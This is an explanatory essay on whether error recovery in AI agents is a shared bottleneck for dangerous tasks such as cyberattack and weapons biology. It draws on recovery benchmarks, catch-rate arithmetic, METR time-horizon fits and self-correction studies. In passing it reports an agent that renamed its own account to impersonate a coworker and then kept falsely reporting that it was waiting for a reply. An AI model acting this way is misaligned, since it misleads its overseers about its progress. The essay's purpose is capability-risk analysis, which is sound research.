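# Error detection and recovery in AI agents, and whether they would unlock many dangerous tasks at once

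## The claim, and what agents do when a step fails

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Agents repair software, fill in web forms and analyse data, and one job can take hundreds of steps. Over that many steps, something usually goes wrong. A click lands in the wrong box, a program returns an error message, or an early guess turns out to be false. Whether the agent still completes the job depends a good deal on what it does next.

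Some of the jobs a person might give an agent are dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network or working towards a biological weapon. On one view, agents fail to finish such jobs mainly because they handle their own mistakes badly. They miss the step that went wrong, notice it but cannot find the cause, or keep trying what has already failed. If that is right, an agent that became good at handling mistakes would get better at many dangerous jobs at once, even jobs with no subject matter in common. A shared bottleneck is a missing skill that holds back several dangerous kinds of work in this way.

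The claim matters mostly because it affects how much warning there would be. If cyberattack and weapons biology were each held back by a lack of field-specific expertise, a jump in one would leave the other about where it was. With a shared bottleneck, slow progress in biology would be poor reassurance, because an improvement engineers made for ordinary office work could remove the obstacle there too, without anyone training a model on anything dangerous.

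Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can attack computer systems, made a version of the claim about cyberattack in its late 2025 article *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Models at the time did well on self-contained puzzles but poorly in realistic networks. Irregular attributed the gap to weaknesses in planning over thousands of interactions, keeping track of the network and of earlier actions, and recovering from errors and dead ends. It described long attack chains as "an effective barrier" but warned against relying on that barrier to last. The general claim goes further than Irregular did, because it makes recovery the main weakness and extends beyond cyberattack.

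### The agent loop

The model starts with a goal and a first view of its surroundings, such as a web page or a list of files, and writes an action. The scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and retry rules, carries out the action and returns the result, or observation. The model reads the observation and writes the next action. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, notes that the model's input grows with each exchange, so an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may use up its context window, the most text the model can handle in one call.

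Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the loop into one line of notation. Let $g$ be the goal and $\tau_{\le t}$ the record of all reasoning, actions and observations up to step $t$. The agent then picks its next action by

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t}),$$

where $\pi$, the policy, gives the probability of each possible action. A mistake made at step 3 is still in the record at step 30, and every later choice depends on that record. The formula also has no term for whether the last step was correct. The agent has to infer that from the observations, and some observations are no help. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, give the example of an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and gets back a message reporting success.

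### Errors, failures and recovery

Engineers have long distinguished mistakes from their consequences. The standard reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), separates faults, errors and failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to agents. It defines a fault as a candidate cause, an error as a deviation in the state of the agent or its surroundings, and a failure as a breach of what the task required. A run is one attempt at a task, from first step to last. An error is therefore a wrong step or a wrong state within a run, and it may or may not lead to failure.

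*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition of an error. It counts a step as an error only if the step is a decision that changes something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Even by this definition, a run can contain an error and succeed if a later step makes up for it.

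Duan and colleagues built the ReInBench dataset from 1,259 recorded runs, and one example from it shows the stages. An agent is searching for a flight from Seattle on Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA", the airport's code, there. At step 5 it recognises the problem, and at step 8 it reopens Delta's site to resume the search.

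The error begins at step 3, but nothing has failed yet, because a few more clicks can fix it. Detection happens at step 5, when the agent recognises that something has gone wrong. "Recognises" does not imply awareness here. Researchers code it from an agent's written acknowledgement or from an action plainly aimed at the problem. Diagnosis is finding the cause, which here is that the text went into the address bar. The empty departure field would have looked much the same if the page had been slow or the airport code unknown, but either cause would have needed a different remedy. Recovery is removing an error or its effects within the same run. At step 8 the agent is back on the airline's site but has not yet found a flight.

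Duan and colleagues mark where an error begins, where the agent recognises it and where it recovers, but they don't mark diagnosis separately, so a reader has to infer it from the agent's next moves. *ReflexGrad* (2025) includes a case where the diagnosis is written out. An agent in a simulated household has to heat a tomato and put it in a cabinet, and it tries the stove. After four steps with low progress scores, the scaffold starts a slower process, which writes that heating in this simulation requires a microwave. The agent takes the tomato to the microwave and finishes the task.

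Diagnosis is a separate step from detection because the cause of a failure can come well before the failure becomes visible. In the flight search it was two steps back, and in longer runs the distance can be much greater. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The original fault typically came about a fifth of the way through, and the median gap between it and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, human annotators mark the root-cause step separately from the first step where the failure becomes visible. A remedy chosen without a diagnosis may also have nothing to do with the problem. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) gives the example of handing an agent an exhaustive software manual when its problem is an impossible physical action.

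In a variant of the flight search, the agent writes at step 5 that the departure field is still empty and concludes that its typing did not register. It clicks on the same spot and types "SEA" into the address bar again. The agent has detected the error but misidentified the cause, so it repeats the error and could keep doing so until it runs out of steps. Some retries make matters worse. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) studies agents whose code stops partway through, after changing something in an outside service. Rerunning the whole block can make the same change twice.

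Or suppose the agent types "SEA" into the address bar, never notices the mistake, and moves on to the destination and the date. The site has already filled in Seattle from the visitor's location, so the search returns the right flights. The task succeeds without the agent detecting, diagnosing or recovering from the error.

Whether the lucky agent recovered depends on how a study scores recovery. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it contains a mistake and still solves the task, so this run would count if they judged the misplaced typing to be an error. They chose this rule deliberately, because they hold that only the final outcome rescues a run. Duan and colleagues count a recovery when the particular error goes away, even if the agent never visibly recognizes it. For example, an agent flips back and forth between two product pages, though it already has the evidence to choose,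 and eventually chooses one. Dokme and colleagues score the repair and the task separately. In one of their test environments, 40 of 84 successful continuations left the original error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. "Recovery rates" from different studies may therefore not measure the same thing.

Agents are not always lucky enough to recover from a failed step. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

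### The argument in five premises

To get from flight searches and chat accounts to a simultaneous rise in several dangers, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Dangerous work is a long chain of dependent steps.
2. Uncaught errors are what mostly break the chain.
3. Recovery is one skill that serves many domains.
4. That skill is improving.
5. Once it arrived, no other barrier would hold.

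The claim depends partly on each of these. If dangerous tasks were short, an agent could finish them without needing to recover from an error. If agents failed mostly because they lacked knowledge, catching more errors would help only a little. If an agent had to learn recovery separately in each field, dangerous tasks would become possible one at a time, and if recovery had stopped improving, there would be no particular reason to expect them soon. If some other barrier remained, recovery might be necessary for dangerous tasks but not enough to make them possible.

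**Long chains.** The evidence here is partly descriptions of what an intrusion or a laboratory project involves, and partly arithmetic, since small chances of failure add up over many steps. A step count alone can be misleading. The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions over 22 minutes but changed only two things outside itself, the renamed account and the misdirected message. Wang and colleagues instead call a task long when its outcome depends materially on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions, which is the kind of length the premise requires.

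**Uncaught errors.** Several groups have gone through agents' runs step by step to find where they went wrong. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Among runs with an identifiable first mistake, 69.5% never solved the task, and in 38.5% the agent never noticed the mistake. About 43% of the failed runs, however, went wrong gradually, with no single turning point. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of their failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, calls this pattern the "no-recovery bottleneck". These studies only record what happened, so to learn how many runs would have been saved by catching the error, researchers have to intervene and catch it themselves.

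The premise that error recovery is one skill raises two questions. The first is whether detection, diagnosis and recovery improve together. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in agents' tools, scored noticing, replanning and recovering separately, and wrote that handling such events "is not a single skill". The second is whether an agent that recovers well in one kind of work also does so in another. The comparison by Rahman and colleagues is suggestive. Their software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages revealed what the agents' reasoning had missed. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Some of what looks like an agent's skill may therefore come from its environment. Duan and colleagues add a smaller-scale check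 of whether recovering from one error goes with recovering from a later error of a different type.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* attributes the growing length of the tasks that agents can finish mainly to reliability and error recovery. It credits this explanation to METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by another model. They saw that agents had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes, where earlier agents had repeated unsuccessful actions, but still struggled in settings without clear feedback. The sample is small, and the models are now old. Comparisons of several models on the same tasks, such as the one in ReInBench, provide more direct evidence about the premise.

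The claim assumes that **no other barrier** would keep agents from dangerous tasks once they could detect and recover from errors. Some errors cannot be undone, however well the agent understands them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) lists three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has already seen, received or acted on the change. Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine which of their 129 errors could be fixed at all. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and could not settle the other 57. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how long language models can keep executing a task correctly, recommends self-correction specifically for tasks where mistakes are "acceptable and easy to undo". Other possible barriers,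 such as missing knowledge or materials, have nothing to do with mistakes. Tests in cyberattack and biological laboratory work are the most direct evidence on this assumption, because they can reveal an agent that recovers well from errors but still gets stuck.

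## How catching errors changes the odds of finishing a long task

Suppose a task consists of $N$ steps, the agent has to get every one of them right, and each step goes right with probability $p$ whatever happened before it. The chance of finishing is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^N.$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that its chance drops below one half at 69 steps. At 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000. So an agent can look very reliable on short tasks and still fail almost every long one. But these figures apply only if a single wrong step ruins the run, with no chance of recovery.

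### Adding a catch rate

Let $c$ be the catch rate, the share of errors that the agent detects, diagnoses and repairs in time. A step now does lasting damage only if it goes wrong, which has probability $1-p$, and the agent also fails to catch it, which has probability $1-c$. The chance of finishing becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^N.$$

With 100 steps at $p = 0.99$, an agent that catches none of its errors succeeds 37% of the time. A catch rate of 0.8 raises that to 82%, and a catch rate of 0.95 raises it to 95%. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer tasks, also at $p = 0.99$.

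| Steps | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.73$ | $c = 0.80$ | $c = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 76% | 82% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 7% | 14% | 61% |

Recovery hardly affects the odds of finishing a 10-step task, but it largely determines whether an agent finishes one of 1,000 steps. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps and catches and fixes a share $c$ of them, the task length at which it has an even chance of finishing grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-c)$. That length is 69 steps with no recovery, about 350 at $c = 0.8$ and about 1,400 at $c = 0.95$. Because it depends on the share of errors that still get through, raising $c$ from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the feasible length, just as raising it from 0 to 0.5 does.

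The mathematical case for a shared bottleneck is that if the catch rate rose by the same amount in several fields, the feasible task length would grow by the same factor in each, and tasks that had been far too long could become feasible at about the same time. Nothing in the formula implies that the catch rate would rise equally in every field.

A high catch rate is also hard to reach, because the chances of detection, diagnosis and repair multiply. If each is 90%, $c$ is only $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. For $c$ to reach 0.95, each must be about 98%. An agent that notices half of its errors cannot have a catch rate above 0.5, however good it is at fixing the ones it notices.

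The formula is optimistic in one respect, because it ignores the extra steps that repairs take. Those steps bring new chances of error and use up the budget. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Some steps allow no second attempt, such as sending a message that somebody reads straight away. Suppose five of the 100 steps are like this, and the agent gets each of them right 90% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, which caps the success rate of the whole run. Raising the catch rate on the other 95 steps from 0 to 0.95 still takes overall success from 23% to 56%, but better recovery can then add only about 3 more percentage points. To raise the cap, the agent would have to get those five steps right the first time more often.

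### Falling off track and getting back

So far every step has had the same chance of going wrong. Real runs are not like that, partly because an earlier mistake stays in the record the agent reads and can make another mistake more likely. A simple way to allow for this is to treat a run as being either on track or off track. At each step, a run that is on track goes off with probability $q$, and a run that is off track returns with probability $r$. After many steps, the share of runs on track settles at

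$$\frac{r}{q+r}.$$

With $q = 0.03$ and $r = 0.25$, the agent has an 89% chance of being on track, whether it has taken 100 steps or 10,000. If $r$ is only 0.01, the chance is 25%. So if every error could always be repaired, the length of the task would eventually stop mattering, and success would depend on how quickly the agent recovers from errors compared with how often it makes them.

Wang and colleagues use a model with a third state, irreversible failure, which an off-track run enters with probability $b$ at each step. Their numbers are illustrative, not measured. With $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, increasing $r$ from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance that a run avoids irreversible failure for 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Over 1,000 steps, the same agent would end up on track less than 1% of the time. With even a modest risk of irreversible failure, the chance of success again declines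 as tasks get longer, and recovery only slows that decline.

An off-track run in this model ends in one of two ways, and the chance that the agent gets back before the damage becomes permanent is

$$\frac{r}{r+b} = \frac{0.25}{0.25+0.05} \approx 0.83.$$

This serves as the catch rate in the earlier formula. It depends on the agent, through $r$, and on how long errors stay repairable in its environment, through $b$. If $b$ rose to 0.25, the same agent would catch only half of its errors. An agent could therefore have a high catch rate in a code repository, where it can restore an old version of a file, and a much lower one where errors become permanent sooner, even if its skill at recovery is the same in both.

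### METR's time horizon

Nobody has measured $p$ and $c$ across a wide range of long tasks. The best-known data on how success falls with task length come from METR, whose measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has agents attempt it several times. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a person takes three seconds to pick out a shell script from four file names, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

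For each agent, METR fits the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h - \log t)\bigr),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. Success is therefore one half when $t = h$, and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. In the original paper, the horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%.

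A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also leaves out work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, which is close to the chain of dependent steps that the argument about recovery assumes.

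The measure has become hard to interpret for the most capable models. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show its limit. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

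In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam objects more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents do in real research. He also argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

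A longer horizon can come from making fewer errors or from catching more of them, so it is not by itself evidence of better recovery. In the catch-rate formula, $(1-p)$ and $(1-c)$ appear only as a product, so an agent that catches four out of five errors does exactly as well as one that catches none but makes a fifth as many. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs of recovery in the shape of the curve.

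### What the shape of the curve can show

The argument depends on the failure rate, or hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this rate is roughly constant for each minute a person would need to do the task. If so, the chance of success decays exponentially as tasks get longer, and the agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes one day's work half the time would finish two days' work a quarter of the time.

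Under the model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in Ord's data, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord thought this close enough given the noise. He took the overall fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

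The inference about recovery is weaker than the one about subtasks. If $p$ and $c$ stay the same throughout a task, the catch-rate formula also gives a constant failure rate, whether $c$ is 0 or 0.95. A constant rate would show that the balance of errors and repairs doesn't change during the task, but not how many errors the agent repairs.

Ord also noticed that people's success fell more slowly than his model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, whereas the model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the model's prediction for six.) He suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the pattern might come from combining results from people of different ability.

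Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change:

$$S(t) = \exp\bigl\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\bigr\}.$$

The Weibull curve gives $S(t)$, the chance of success on a task of length $t$, where $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, with the strongest models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. He read this as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, and that people are better at correcting errors.

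The shape strongly affects success rates on tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. If three agents all have a one-hour horizon, the one with a constant failure rate has a 6% chance of finishing a four-hour task, compared with 20% for one with $\kappa = 0.6$ and 31% for one with the human value of 0.37. On a six-minute task the order reverses, and their chances are 93%, 84% and 74% respectively.

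In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all, mainly because these fits put $\kappa$ significantly below 1 for every model. He also pointed out that $\kappa$ had barely changed over the years, while the failure rate had fallen for tasks of all lengths. If $\kappa$ did measure recovery, this would count against the claim that recovery is improving, because almost all the progress would have come from other improvements.

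Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve did, doing better for seven models and worse for seven. He warned that overfitting is easy with two correlated parameters and limited data. The choice of curve matters a great deal for work that must be reliable. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and that the data don't show which is right.

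A more basic problem is that METR's curve compares final results on tasks of different lengths rather than following an agent through a task, and those tasks differ in more than length. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, and that neither rate ever changes. Across the whole set, the success rate falls by 37% over the first ten minutes of task length, by 25% over the next ten and by only 11% between minutes 40 and 50. The decline slows because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier half, not because the agent becomes steadier as it works.

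Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved its extent in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies the failure rate, and all tasks share a shape $k$ that describes how the rate changes within a task. A fitted $\kappa$ therefore shows only that $k$ is at least $\kappa$, so Hamilton's 0.6 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant failure rate on tasks of varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave $\kappa = 0.53$, which on Hamilton's reading would mean a clear decline in the failure rate.

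METR's own curve has much the same problem. Falling, constant and rising failure rates can all produce it whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, which covers most of the range in METR's original paper. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish them. For some AI models, including GPT-5 in METR's older data, the ratio in Zhao's fits is slightly above a quarter, and only a rising rate can then produce the curve within this statistical model. This part of the argument is well supported because it applies results that demographers and statisticians have known for decades.

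Human time may also be a poor measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. It hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so growing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than growing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats a task's duration as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent, instead of modeling the task as a chain of subtasks. It claims to explain the data about as well. On that account, agents fail at longer tasks because those tasks are harder, and the fall in success rates need not come from accumulating errors.

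### What repeated runs add

Running an agent more than once on each task helps show how much the tasks differ in difficulty for it, which the single-run success rate does not. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its runs at one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

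METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what looks like a 50% chance of success therefore reflects differences between tasks. An agent that fails a task on every attempt may lack something that better error recovery would not supply.

Zhao uses the agreement between runs to work out the direction of the failure rate. In the model, a single run of task $i$ succeeds with probability $\exp\{-Z_i(t/s)^k\}$, where $Z_i$ is the task's difficulty. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that, $\exp\{-2Z_i(t/s)^k\}$. Doing the task twice is thus like doing one longer task with twice the accumulated risk, and how much longer depends on $k$. Averaged over all tasks, this gives

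$$P(\text{both runs succeed at length } t) = S\bigl(2^{1/k}\,t\bigr),$$

where $S$ is the single-run curve.

If the failure rate is constant, $k = 1$ and the equivalent task is twice as long. The equivalent task is less than twice as long if the rate rises during a task, and more than twice as long if it falls. For example, suppose both runs succeed on 40% of one-hour tasks. If a single run succeeds 40% of the time on two-hour tasks, that would suggest a constant rate. Reaching 40% at 85 minutes would suggest a rising rate ($k = 2$), and reaching it at four hours would suggest a falling one ($k = 0.5$).

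Zhao applied this to two sets of runs that METR has made public, the original with 170 tasks and a larger one with 228, which METR (2026) introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The sets share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. A falling failure rate would show up as a value of $1/k$ above one. No model had a 95% confidence interval entirely above one in either set, so the evidence for declining failure rates disappears once the analysis includes repeated runs. As Zhao says, this failure to find a decline does not prove that there is none.

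Some results point the other way. For all five of the strongest models in the older data, the interval lay entirely below one, which suggests a rising rate. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54, so two runs of a task both succeeded about as often as one run of a task 23% longer. The newer data are less clear. Most of the strongest models again had intervals below one, but none of the ten did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

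The result also depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. One is that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. Runs that METR launches together might all fail because of the same technical fault, which would make the failure rate seem to rise when it doesn't. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches where possible, and the figures for the five older models come from those comparisons. The result also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that METR's curve has the right form, and that the choice of which tasks to rerun does not distort the sample. Zhao did not correct for testing many models at once. AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, which Zhao then checked.

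The most doubtful assumption is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that carries on for another hour. Without it, a value of $k$ above 1 could mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time does, rather than that errors pile up during a run. METR's data cannot separate these explanations, because each task appears at only one length.

Zhao suggests an experiment in which researchers cut the same task off at several points, run each version many times, and plant errors in some of the runs. They could then see whether agents fail more often as a task goes on, how much of that comes from their earlier mistakes, and how often they recover.

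## Whether reasoning models correct their own answers

A model working through a maths problem on its own gets no error message or failed test when it goes wrong, so it can find a mistake only by rechecking what it has written. Improving its answer with no outside information about whether the answer was right is called intrinsic self-correction. Tests of intrinsic self-correction show how much of the catch rate could come from the model alone.

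### Asking a model to check its work

In 2023 several groups reported large gains from having a model answer a question, review its answer and write down any problems, then answer again using the review. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) got similar gains with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only when, as in the earlier experiments, software compared the model's answer with the correct one after each round and ended the routine if they matched.

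The table shows accuracy with and without that help, after up to two rounds of review. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, with answer key | Reviewed, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
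| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key helped because it kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. This is a large advantage on multiple-choice questions. Suppose GPT-3.5 had not reviewed its answers but had guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried whenever the software asked it to continue. With five options and two extra guesses, it would have corrected half of its wrong answers and scored about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

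Without the answer key, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

The catch-rate formula leaves this kind of damage out, because it assumes that checking never harms a step that was already right. Let $A$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The review then changes accuracy by

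$$(1-A)\,f - A\,s.$$

False alarms matter more as models become more accurate. A review helps a model that is right half the time as long as $f$ is larger than $s$, but for a model that is right 95% of the time, $f$ has to be more than 19 times as large as $s$.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the wording of the request had caused much of the damage. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked only whether its answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field". Liu and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero.

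Under these conditions, all four main models improved, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points when averaged across the benchmarks. The wording of the review request affected accuracy much more than correction did. GPT-4 averaged 89.1% before review, 89.7% after a neutral request and 80.5% after a request to find problems. Two models from the Qwen 2.5 family gained more, about 4 and 12 points. But the one that gained 12 was initially less accurate than smaller models in the family, so the second prompt may have made up for a poor response to the first.

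Temperature cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Huang and colleagues had also tested two models at temperature zero. Accuracy fell for both models with all three wordings of the request they tried, though by as little as half a point for a version of GPT-4 with the mildest wording. So for the better models of 2023, the two papers disagree over whether accuracy rose or fell by about a point. Neither paper found a model that could reliably distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

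### Rewarding the right final answer

Prompting can only use the checking ability a model already has, but training might add to it. The obvious method is to train the model on examples of successful corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems. Before this training, the model got 52.6% right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. On the second attempt, it corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

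Training the model on its own successful corrections made it no better at correcting itself, and its score fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right prevented most of the damage but also most of the correcting. One version learned to leave its answers alone, scoring 55.0% on both attempts, with no problem going from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues also found that a model could get better at fixing the mistakes in its training examples while getting worse at fixing the mistakes it made itself after training.

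Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes. It attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But if the score depends only on the final answer, a model can score well by getting the first attempt right and then copying it. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, counters this in two stages. It first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, so there are still mistakes to fix. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus when the second improves on the first.

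In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the remainder when $4 \cdot 6 \cdot 8$ is divided by 7. It first multiplies out to 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, gets 24, and correctly answers 3. On the maths problems, the untrained model's score fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts. SCoRe improved that change by 15.6 points, so the trained model's score rose by about 4.4 points after it checked its work with no outside help.

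*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simpler approach at a much larger scale. To train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company rewarded only right final answers and a required format, with no bonus for corrections and no human examples of reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions. Each solution then received a score relative to the rest of its group,

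$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$. Leaving the format reward aside, if four of the 16 solutions are right, each of those four scores about $+1.7$ and each of the others about $-0.6$. Training makes everything in a high-scoring solution more likely. If one of the four reached the right answer by writing "wait" and going back to an earlier line, that habit gets reinforced too, although nobody marked it as useful.

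During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and presented it as a sign that the model had learned to rethink.

A solution that is right from the start earns the same reward as one that goes wrong and recovers, so the reward does not show whether the model learned to avoid mistakes or to fix them. Time horizons have the same ambiguity.

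### The same mistake in two places

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these causes by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. One item asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the answer 3. A model corrected the 3 to 2 when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

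Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the user's message}}.$$

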